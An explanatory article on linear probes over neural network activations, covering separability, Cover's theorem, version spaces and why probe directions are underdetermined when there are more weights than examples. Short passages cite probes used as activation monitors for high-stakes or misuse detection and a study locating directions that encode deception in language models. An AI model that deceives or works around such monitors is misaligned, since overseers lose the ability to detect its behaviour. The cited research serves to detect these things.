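# Linear probes on separable data and how far their directions are arbitrary

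## What is a linear probe, and why is its direction read as a concept?

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether the network carries a given piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a photograph shows a horse. The probe computes a weighted sum of that activity and compares it to a threshold. The weights form a vector, and many researchers interpret its direction as the direction in which the network represents the concept. How justified this interpretation is depends partly on how many examples they trained the probe on.

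### Activations and the hidden dimension

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer transforms one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one input, and the length of that list is the hidden dimension, d. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model often used in this research, d is 4,096, so each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

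Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold one vector per token at every layer. A researcher who wants a single activation per sentence therefore has to pick a layer, then either choose one token's vector or combine several. Many take the vector at the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole text. Others average over the tokens or take the largest value in each coordinate. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) tried all three methods on financial texts in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* and found that none was best overall.

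### Building a probe

Suppose the concept is positive sentiment. The researcher collects reviews, labels each one as positive or negative, runs them through the model and stores the activations. The probe trains on n of these labelled examples. The model stays frozen throughout.

The probe gives each activation x a score:

score(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of 4,096 weights, w·x is the sum of each coordinate of x times its weight, and b is a number that shifts the threshold. A positive score means "concept present" and a negative one means "concept absent".

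Training consists of choosing w and b, and the usual method is logistic regression. It turns a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of 0 means 50 percent and a score of 3 means about 95 percent. Write y = +1 for an example that has the concept and y = −1 for one that lacks it. The logistic loss is then

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))),

with the sum running over the n examples and one weight vector w for all of them. An example that scores 3 on the correct side of zero adds about 0.05 to the sum, one that scores 0 adds 0.69, and one that scores 3 on the wrong side adds 3.05. An optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step, searches for the w and b with the lowest loss. The loss is convex, which means that the search cannot get stuck in a false bottom. Convexity does not promise that a single lowest point exists.

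A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so researchers hold out some labelled examples from training. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the probe classifies correctly, and held-out accuracy is the same share for the held-out examples. In *RAPTOR*, for example, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train on about 64 percent of their examples, choose settings on 16 percent and test on the remaining 20 percent.

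A probe can be much more accurate on its training data than on new data. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts such as "dog" and "building", each on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, but the average accuracy on new images was 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

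### The geometry of the weights

The activations that score zero form the probe's boundary, w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a line with two coordinates, a plane with three, and in general a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane. If u and v are any two points on the hyperplane, both score zero, so w·u + b = 0 and w·v + b = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0, which means that w is perpendicular to u − v. Since u − v can point in any direction along the hyperplane, w is perpendicular to all of them. Moving an activation parallel to the hyperplane therefore leaves its score unchanged, while moving it along w changes the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

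Multiplying w and b by ten makes the predicted probabilities more extreme but keeps every point on the same side of the boundary. Researchers therefore usually discard the length of w and report the probe direction, the unit vector w/‖w‖.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even a modest cosine between two probes is unlikely to be due to chance.

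The difference of means is an alternative to the probe direction that needs no optimiser. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that it depends only on these two averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training example to improve the classification. The two directions can differ even with unlimited data, because activations spread unevenly around their averages.

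### From thermometer to concept

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes as measuring instruments. They attached a separate classifier to each of many layers of an image network and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost continuously from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block. The results were error rates, and interpreting them did not depend on where any weight vector pointed.

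Some early layers of the Inception v3 network hold a few million numbers per image. A probe with that many weights might fit even random labels, which would make its results worthless, so Alain and Bengio advised reducing the number of features before fitting, for example by keeping a random subset.

Researchers soon went from using probes as measuring tools to reading their directions as concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trace this change to Been Kim and colleagues, who in 2018 replaced the network's output classes with concepts chosen by the researcher, such as "striped", and called the resulting weight vector a concept activation vector.

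One reason to read a direction as a concept comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that differences in meaning often show up as roughly constant differences between these vectors. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) adds an argument from the design of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a fixed vector with the final activation, and parts of its attention mechanism are linear too. If the network extracts a feature through such a linear step, that step depends only on the activation's component along a fixed direction, which is the same whatever the surrounding text.

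They tested the idea by training a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent, so a network can evidently use information that a linear probe misses. The probe did succeed in the training runs where the network happened to form a regular circular structure.

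The argument supports the existence of a direction that the network itself uses, but a researcher who fits a probe on a limited set of labels may find a different direction that separates the same examples just as well. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related distinction between two claims. The first is that a hyperplane separates the classes. The second is that changing only the concept in the input shifts the activation in a consistent direction. The first holds for many modern models, but it does not guarantee the second.

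### Three uses of a probe

Researchers put probes to three kinds of work: detecting a concept, identifying the direction that represents it, and changing the network's behaviour.

Detection is the most established practical use of probes. A probe adds little computation because the network already computes the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports performance comparable to that of medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. The best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations when allowed one false alarm per hundred harmless ones, so the paper recommends it as a first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, though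 several of the designs tested are more elaborate than a linear probe.

Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes on n = 1,000 sentences to detect environmental, social and governance topics, using four models, including Llama-3.1-8B with d = 4,096. On 500 further sentences, the probes were on average 6.1 percentage points more accurate than the models' own yes-or-no answers. Each probe combined the scores of separate classifiers at nearly every layer, 31 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, so it had no single w to interpret.

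A probe used only as a detector does not need an interpretation of its weight vector w. Held-out accuracy tests its performance directly, and two probes with different weights are interchangeable for this purpose if they classify inputs the same way. They may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones, but we can detect that failure by testing on long texts, without interpreting w.

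Identifying w with the concept is a stronger claim, and held-out accuracy is weak evidence for it. The image probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had n = 100 and used activations from a late block of ResNet-50. For a standard image, that block outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, so d is about 100,000.

To see what the probes had learned, the researchers collected images without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those images as the positive examples. They did the same for the other concepts. Although no training image for the second probes contained the target concept, these probes detected it with 74 percent accuracy on average, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". The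 ordinary probes were apparently detecting, in large part, the setting in which a concept tends to appear.

The third use is intervention by steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Gao and colleagues scale the probe's weights w to a unit vector v and replace the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. This raises the probe's score by α‖w‖, so a researcher can calculate the α needed for the probe to output any chosen probability.

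Gao and colleagues reached their target probability every time, but the algebra guarantees this, so it doesn't show whether the text changes as intended. They therefore also had a language model judge the steered texts blind, and their directions controlled sentiment better than a competing method's. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), adding or subtracting probe weights changed the targeted element in a model's description of a street scene and left the rest accurate, at least in the examples shown.

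The choice of direction also affects steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) estimated sentiment directions from n = 1,000 reviews, in Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096) and two other models, and truthfulness directions from a set of questions and answers. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best one for detection had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

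In the reverse operation, deletion, the researcher subtracts from each activation its component along v, leaving x − (v·x)v. The original probe can then no longer tell the examples apart, but a new probe trained on the edited activations often can. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeated this cycle of training and deleting in *Caught in the Act* and found about 20 directions that encode deception in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Deleting a single probe direction may therefore leave most of the information in place.

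### More weights than examples

In each of the cases above with a known n, the activations had more coordinates than there were training examples. A small example shows why this is a problem. Suppose d is 3 and the training set has one positive example at (1, 0, 0) and one negative example at (−1, 0, 0). With b = 0, the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −20) all give these examples scores of +1 and −1. All three probes fit the labels perfectly, yet the cosine similarity between the first and the last is 0.05.

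In a full-size probe with 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,096 mutually perpendicular directions are also perpendicular to every training activation. Adding any of them to the probe's weight vector w leaves every training score unchanged. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, some w fits the labels without error, and so infinitely many do. The w that a researcher reports therefore depends not only on the labels but also on the optimiser, any penalty on the size of the weights, and the scaling of the features.

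## When can a probe separate its training examples perfectly?

A probe with at least as many weights as training examples can almost always classify every example correctly, even if the labels are random. With more examples than weights, random labels usually remain separable until there are about twice as many examples as weights. Both results rest on assumptions that real activations and labels often violate, which can make a perfect fit harder or easier.

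### Separable examples and convex hulls

Labelled examples are linearly separable if some hyperplane classifies them without a single error. In symbols, some w and b satisfy

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every example i.

The textbook chapter *Linear Separability* also lets negative examples score exactly zero. With finitely many examples, this doesn't change which datasets are separable, because lowering b slightly makes those zero scores negative while keeping the positive examples' scores above zero.

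Labelled examples are linearly separable exactly when the convex hull of the positive activations shares no points with that of the negative activations. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

One half of the proof uses the fact that the score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If a hyperplane separates the examples, every point in the positive hull therefore scores above zero and every point in the negative hull scores below zero, so the hulls do not overlap.

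Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet, and let p in the positive hull and q in the negative hull be as close together as possible. Take w = p − q and place the boundary halfway between p and q. If a positive example x had w·x < w·p, a small step from p towards x would stay inside the positive hull and come closer to q, which contradicts the choice of p and q. Every positive example is therefore on p's side of the boundary and at least as far from it as p. The same argument applies to the negative examples and q.

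No line can separate the corners of a square if (0, 0) and (1, 1) are labeled positive and (0, 1) and (1, 0) are labeled negative. This is because the convex hulls of the two classes are the square's diagonals, which cross at (½, ½).

### Fitting any labels when n is at most d

Stack the n activations as the rows of a matrix X, with d columns, and write the labels as a list y of +1s and −1s. With b = 0, a weight vector that solves

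Xw = y

gives every example a score exactly equal to its label, and so separates the examples.

A solution exists whenever the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To see why, consider XXᵀ, the n by n table of dot products between activations. If XXᵀc = 0 for some list of numbers c, then cᵀXXᵀc = ‖Xᵀc‖² = 0. The vector Xᵀc is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights c, and independence means that it can only be zero if c is zero. The table XXᵀ therefore has an inverse, and we can write down a solution:

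w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which gives Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y.

The argument works for any labels. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) could have the labels +1, −1 and +1. Setting w · x equal to each label in turn gives w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2 and w₃ = 2. Any other three labels would also give a solution.

*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a version of this for a model of training data in which every example includes a random component from a D-dimensional space. If D is at least the number of examples, n, these components are linearly independent with probability one. Some set of weights then gives every example a score equal to its observed label, even if that label is wrong.

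The result also explains why the 148 image probes described above reached perfect training accuracy. They had far more weights than training images, so they could have fitted almost any labels.

At most d activations can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so this proof only covers n ≤ d. The examples can still be separable when n > d, because separation only requires each score to have the right sign, while Xw = y fixes the score's exact value. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, note that under mild assumptions a separating hyperplane exists with high probability whenever d > n/2.

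### Cover's count of separable labellings

This threshold comes from a theorem by the information theorist Thomas Cover. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n activations, and Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The theorem is usually dated 1965, when Cover published it in a journal. Cover and Efron trace its core geometric result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to d dimensions.

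The theorem assumes that the activations are in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. In the plane, for example, no two points may lie on the same line through the origin. The number of separable labellings is then

C(n, d) = 2 Σ binom(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to d−1,

where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Apart from n and d, nothing about the activations matters.

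The proof adds one activation at a time. Suppose the first n activations have a separable labelling, and call the new activation z. If some separating hyperplane passes through z, tilting it slightly can put z on either side, so the labelling stays separable whichever label z gets. Otherwise, only one label for z keeps it separable. This is because if two separating hyperplanes put z on opposite sides, we could turn one gradually into the other without misclassifying any of the first n activations, and it would pass through z on the way.

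Each old labelling therefore produces one new labelling, plus a second one if a separating hyperplane can pass through z. Passing through z requires w·z = 0, which leaves w only d−1 free dimensions, so the number of labellings that allow it is C(n, d−1). This gives

C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, applies this rule repeatedly, starting from a single activation with two possible labels. The binomial coefficients combine as in Pascal's triangle to give Cover's formula.

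With d = 3 and n = 4, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. We can find the two exceptions by hand for the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The fourth activation is the sum of the other three, so its score is the sum of their scores. It therefore cannot have a negative score when the other three scores are all positive, or a positive score when they are all negative. A hyperplane through the origin can produce each of the other 14 labellings.

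| Examples (n) | Possible labellings | Separable with d = 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 7 | 128 | 44 | 34% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% |

The share of separable labellings, C(n, d)/2ⁿ, equals the probability that n−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d−1 heads. If n ≤ d, there are at most d−1 tosses, so the probability is 1. If n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so at most d−1 heads means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses cannot end in a tie, so by symmetry the probability is one half.

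Cover used the same comparison for randomly labelled examples that arrive one by one. The number of examples a probe can separate before it first fails has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Its average is 2d, and Cover proposed this figure of two examples per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

In high dimensions, the share of separable labellings falls abruptly around the halfway mark, which is n = 8,192 when d = 4,096. For n = 8,000, the share is the probability of at most 4,095 heads in 7,999 coin tosses. The expected number of heads is 3,999.5, with a standard deviation of about 44.7, so the limit is just over two standard deviations above the mean and about 98 percent of labellings are separable. For n = 8,400, the limit is more than two standard deviations below the mean, and the share is about 1 percent. Orhan derives the normal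 approximation behind these figures. If the labels are random, 5 percent more examples therefore make a nearly certain perfect fit very unlikely.

### The intercept and Radon's theorem

The count so far is for probes with b = 0, but most probes also fit an intercept. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, since w·x + b·1 is a weighted sum of d+1 numbers. Cover's formula then applies with d+1 in place of d, provided the lengthened activations are in general position. Under that condition, a probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, and half of all labellings of 8,194 activations.

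With one more example, there is always some labelling that a linear probe cannot separate. By a theorem that Johann Radon published in 1921, any d+2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, and no hyperplane can separate two such groups.

To prove it, look for numbers a₁, …, a_{d+2}, not all zero, that satisfy

Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢ = 0.

The first condition gives d equations, one per coordinate, and the second gives one more. That makes d+1 equations in d+2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution must exist. The points with positive aᵢ form one group and the rest form another. If we move the second group's terms to the other side of the first condition and divide by the sum of the positive aᵢ, we get a weighted average of the first group that equals a weighted average of the second. This shared point lies in both convex hulls, so no linear probe can separate the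 groups if the first is labelled positive and the second negative.

For four points in the plane, the theorem means that either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or the points form two pairs whose connecting segments cross, as in the square above.

Radon's theorem guarantees only that any 4,098 activations in 4,096 dimensions have at least one split that a linear probe can't separate. If the activations are in general position, exactly two of their 2⁴⁰⁹⁸ possible labellings fail, by Cover's count. A researcher who adds one example beyond the guaranteed limit will therefore almost certainly still get a perfect fit.

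### Departures from general position

Activations are in general position with probability one if they are drawn independently from a distribution that assigns zero probability to every hyperplane through the origin. Real activations may not meet this condition. The simplest exception is when two texts are identical, because they produce the same activation and every probe gives them the same score. This doesn't affect whether the examples are separable if the two labels agree, but if they differ, no hyperplane can separate the examples, however large d is.

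Different texts can also produce duplicate activations. Before the first layer of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the last token depends only on that token. All texts that end in the same full-stop token therefore have the same activation there, and a probe cannot separate them if their labels differ.

Activations may also vary in far fewer than d directions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to this case. The extended count uses the rank r, which is the largest number of linearly independent activations in the set, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number for which every group of s activations is linearly independent. If s equals r, the number of separable labellings is C(n, r). If s is smaller than r but not zero, the number lies between C(n, s) and C(n, r).

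Suppose that activations with 4,096 coordinates all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, so their rank is at most 100. A probe without an intercept can separate at least half of all labellings only if there are 200 or fewer activations. With 1,000 activations, it can separate only a negligible share. Someone who considered only the hidden dimension would expect every labelling to be separable, because 1,000 is less than 4,096.

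Exact low rank is an extreme case. More often, activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in the rest. The small variations still count towards the rank, so a separating hyperplane may exist, but it can require very large weights in those directions. An optimiser that stops early or penalises large weights may not find it.

Labels that carry real signal have the opposite effect. Cover's count gives equal weight to every labelling, including the many that put near-identical activations in opposite classes. If the positive and negative activations form two clusters that do not overlap, a hyperplane can separate them however many examples there are. How far the threshold moves depends on the strength of the signal, and the theory of logistic regression covers this relationship.

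### Separability in language models

Gao and colleagues checked how often separation occurs in practice. They tested the training examples from six labelled text datasets at 28 layers each, giving 168 dataset-layer pairs. For each pair, they put all coordinates on a common scale and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that balances the size of its weights against its training errors. They set the penalty for errors very high, at three levels from 10⁴ to 10⁸, and counted a pair as separable if any run made no training errors.

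By this test, 152 of the 168 pairs (90.5 percent) were separable. As a check, they ran a perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights after each misclassified example. For 144 pairs, it reached zero errors within 2,000 passes through the data.

The table shows these counts alongside the held-out accuracy of the paper's ridge-penalised probes at the best layer, with the range across six language models.

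| Dataset | Separable layers (SVM) | Zero errors (perceptron) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 93.2–94.8% |
| Cities | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 98.8–99.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common (general claims) | 24 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 71.6–74.6% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 of 28 | 20 of 28 | 80.0–90.9% |

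Dividing each coordinate by a positive number before testing for linear separability does not change the result, because a probe can compensate by multiplying the matching weight by the same number. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove more generally that any linear map and shift preserves linear separability if it keeps distinct points distinct.

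The SVM's optimiser often warned that it had not converged, so Gao and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic signal rather than a definitive certificate. The warnings matter more for the 16 failures than for the 152 successes. A hyperplane that makes no training errors separates the examples, rounding errors aside, even if the optimiser had not finished, but a failed search may have missed a hyperplane that exists. The perceptron can also miss one, because although it will eventually find a separating hyperplane if one exists, that may take more than 2,000 passes. The true number of separable pairs is therefore probably 152 or slightly more.

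When it is unclear whether the examples are separable, a linear program could settle the question. Linear programming is a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and up to numerical precision it yields either a separating hyperplane or a point in the convex hulls of both classes.

The count shows that separation is common in this kind of work. But the description of the test omits the model and the number of examples in each dataset, so we cannot tell how much of the separation comes from high dimension and how much from real signal.

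### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

Perfect training accuracy proves that the convex hulls of the two classes do not meet. How much evidence it gives about the concept depends on the number of examples, n, and the dimension of the activations, d. If n is at most d and the activations are linearly independent, a probe can fit any labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the concept. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,400, a probe could fit random labels perfectly only about 1 percent of the time, so a perfect fit is good evidence that the labels are related to the activations. Low rank does not weaken this evidence, because it can only reduce the number of labellings that a probe can separate.

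Alain and Bengio advised keeping only a subset of the features, which makes a perfect fit informative again. With 200 features and 1,000 examples, a probe has practically no chance of perfectly separating randomly labeled examples.

Even when a perfect fit is informative, the training data may not determine the label of a new example. If 1,000 training activations and one new activation in 4,096 dimensions are all linearly independent, the equation Xw = y for all 1,001 has a solution for either label of the new one. So one perfect probe classifies it as positive and another as negative. Cover called such a point ambiguous and showed that new points can be ambiguous even when n is well above d. When n = 4d and d is large, a new activation is ambiguous for about a third of the separable labellings of the training activations.

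Cover deliberately left out two tendencies that help a classifier in practice. Examples of one category tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. Held-out accuracy measures whether these tendencies are enough for the probe to classify new examples correctly. If the labels were coin tosses, held-out accuracy would average 50 percent, however well the probe fitted its training data.

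In the results of Gao and colleagues, datasets that were separable at more layers did not always have higher held-out accuracy. Cities and HateXplain were both separable at 26 of 28 layers, but held-out accuracy was about 99 percent for Cities and below 80 percent for HateXplain. CounterFact was separable at the fewest layers but had higher held-out accuracy than HateXplain or Common. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figures come from penalised probes on six models.

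Held-out accuracy is informative only if the held-out examples are really new. A probe might do well on a statement about a city because its training set contained other statements about that city. Gao and colleagues tested for this by keeping all statements about the same city, or the same CounterFact subject, on one side of the split. Average accuracy at the best layer was 99.4 percent for Cities and 85.8 percent for CounterFact, no lower than with ordinary splits, so the probes' accuracy did not depend on having seen the same city or subject in training.

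## How much do separated examples say about the direction?

Held-out accuracy shows whether one probe works on new examples, but not whether a probe with a very different weight vector would have worked just as well. In high dimensions, some of the weight vectors that separate the training examples perfectly point in almost opposite directions from each other. The examples still rule out some directions, including every direction 90 degrees or more from the difference between the class means.

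### The cone of separating directions

For probes with b = 0, the weight vectors that separate the examples form the set

S = {w : yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 for every i}.

S is usually called the version space. *Playing Billiard in Version Space* describes it as a convex cone with flat sides, each of which comes from a training example.

S is a cone because multiplying w by a positive number changes no signs. It is convex because if w and v both separate the examples, so does aw + cv for any positive a and c. Each score under aw + cv is a times the score under w plus c times the score under v, and both of those scores are on the correct side of zero. S is also open, so a small enough change to w in any direction keeps every score on the correct side. Separation alone therefore never determines a single direction, however many examples there are. With an intercept, the same holds for the pair (w, b).

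If a positive example is at (2, 1) and a negative one is at (−1, −2), the separators are the vectors with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, which fill the wedge between (2, −1) and (−1, 2). This wedge is about 143 degrees wide, so two perfect probes can have a cosine similarity close to −0.8.

A wide gap between the classes helps detection, but it also lets more directions separate the examples. Suppose that w has length one, every example scores at least γ on the correct side of the threshold, and no activation is longer than R. Adding a vector e to w changes each score by at most ‖e‖R, so w + e still separates the examples if ‖e‖ is less than γ/R. With γ = 1 and R = 10, w can turn by more than 5 degrees in any direction and still separate the examples.

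Following work by Elizabeth Gardner, physicists have calculated how similar two separators are on average when the labels are random. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* describes their measure, q, as the average overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from all those that fit the labels. According to *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022), q is close to zero when there are few examples per weight. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains that q rises with more examples and approaches 1 at two examples per weight. Cover's threshold is also two examples per weight, so the separators of random labels become nearly unique just before there are none.

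### Directions that leave every training score unchanged

If a vector u is perpendicular to every training activation, the weights w and w + tu give identical training scores for any number t. Any loss function computed from those scores therefore has the same value for both. These vectors u form the null space of the activations, which has at least 3,896 dimensions when there are d = 4,096 activation dimensions and n = 200 training examples.

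Suppose w has no component in the null space, so that it is perpendicular to u, and let r be the length of tu divided by the length of w. The cosine similarity between w and w + tu is then

‖w‖/‖w + tu‖ = 1/√(1 + r²).

If tu is three times as long as w, the cosine between w and w + tu is 1/√10, or 0.32. If it is ten times as long, the cosine is 1/√101, or 0.10. Subtracting tu from w also leaves the training scores unchanged, and the cosine between w + tu and w − tu is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the length of tu divided by the length of w.

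| Length of tu relative to w | Cosine of w and w + tu | Cosine of w + tu and w − tu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.98 |

Cases like these are common. If we draw weight vectors with independent normal coordinates and keep only those that separate the 200 examples with b = 0, the labels constrain only the part of w in the span of the activations (the set of all their weighted sums). That part holds about 200/4,096, or 5 percent, of the squared length of w. The null-space parts of two such vectors are independent and contribute nothing to their dot product on average. The average cosine between two random separators therefore cannot exceed about 0.05, whatever the activations are.

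Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call the set of separating hyperplanes for their image probes "enormous". They reduced it by summing each feature over all positions in the network's grid before training, which left 2,048 weights. This improved the match between probe and concept on most of their measures. With 100 training images, however, the null space still had at least 1,948 dimensions.

Steering has a similar problem with a different null space. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) considers directions that, to a first approximation, do not affect a model's output, so adding one to a steering vector does not change the vector's effect. The model determines this null space, so collecting more labels does not shrink it.

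They also compared two sentiment directions in a version of Llama-3.1-8B. One was the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, and the other was the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between them was −0.54, but steering with either led to similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had changed the text much, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the algebra.

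### Why held-out scores can still differ

Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that when d exceeds n, some directions that fit the training data generalise well and others do not. They can differ on new data because a new activation z usually has a component outside the span of the training activations. For u in the null space, w + tu gives z a score that differs from that of w by t(u·z). If this term is large enough, the predicted label changes.

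How much this matters depends on how much new activations vary along u. Suppose w has length 1, new scores under w have a standard deviation of 1, and tu has length 10. If new activations vary along u independently of their scores under w, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the extra term in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two probes' scores then have a correlation of 0.995, although the cosine between their directions is 0.10. If the standard deviation along u is 0.5 instead, the score correlation falls to about 0.20.

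Language model activations often vary very little in most directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. The study weighted the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the test activations, which makes it equal to the correlation between the probes' scores on those activations. This weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

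A large angle between two probes may therefore make little difference to detection. Steering is more sensitive to the angle because it adds the whole vector to the activation, including any component that hardly affects the scores.

### What separation does fix

Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations of the positive and negative examples. If a probe separates the examples, its average score is above zero for the positives and below zero for the negatives, so

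w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = (w·μ₊ + b) − (w·μ₋ + b) > 0.

Every separator therefore makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference of means. The proof uses only the signs of the scores, so it holds for any optimiser, penalty or scaling that yields a perfect fit.

Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, prove a related result for data that no hyperplane can separate. If the two classes overlap sufficiently and no coordinate is redundant, the weights with the lowest logistic loss also lie within 90 degrees of the difference of means, even with outliers or unequal spreads. The theorem requires at least d + 1 examples, so it does not apply to a probe with 200 examples and 4,096 weights, although the one-line proof above does.

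The 90-degree limit is weak. Half of all directions satisfy it, and in 4,096 dimensions nearly all of those are almost perpendicular to the difference of means. Separation implies more than this, because the same subtraction works for any single positive example x₊ and negative example x₋:

w·(x₊ − x₋) > 0.

With 100 examples of each class, w must meet 10,000 conditions, one for each pair of a positive and a negative example. Any direction that meets them all gives the lowest-scoring positive example a higher score than the highest-scoring negative one, so some choice of b separates the examples. We can therefore conclude from separation only that the direction meets these conditions.

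### The span and what it leaves open

Many training methods never use the freedom that the null space offers. To see why, write any weight vector as w = s + u, where s lies in the span of the training activations and u is perpendicular to all of them. The training scores depend only on s and b. Because s and u are perpendicular,

‖w‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖u‖².

A ridge penalty charges for ‖u‖² while the training loss gains nothing from it, so the best solution has u = 0.

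Gradient descent has the same effect if it starts from zero, even without a penalty. The gradient of the logistic loss is

∇L = −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ/(1 + exp(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))),

which is a weighted sum of the training activations. Each step adds a multiple of this gradient to w, so w never leaves the span. If the optimiser starts from random weights instead, their null-space component stays in w unchanged throughout training. For squared error, Vardi describes the outcome exactly: with very small steps, training ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting point.

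The null-space component is therefore zero by convention, and the labels provide no evidence that the network's own direction lacks such a component. Other conventions are possible. In *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Schaeffer, Chueh and colleagues (2023) show that ridge weights are always perpendicular to the null space, but that weights from the lasso, which penalises their absolute values, are not always so.

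One of their synthetic datasets shows how choosing the wrong convention can give inaccurate weights. It has 50 curves, each with 201 points and each a multiple of the same parabola. The quantity to predict is the average height of the curve, so the true weights are all equal. But the weights from a ridge fit lie in the span of the curves, so they must be a multiple of the parabola, which gives the last point nine times the weight of the first. With a negligible penalty and no noise, the fit predicts perfectly, although the cosine between its weights and the true ones is only 0.88.

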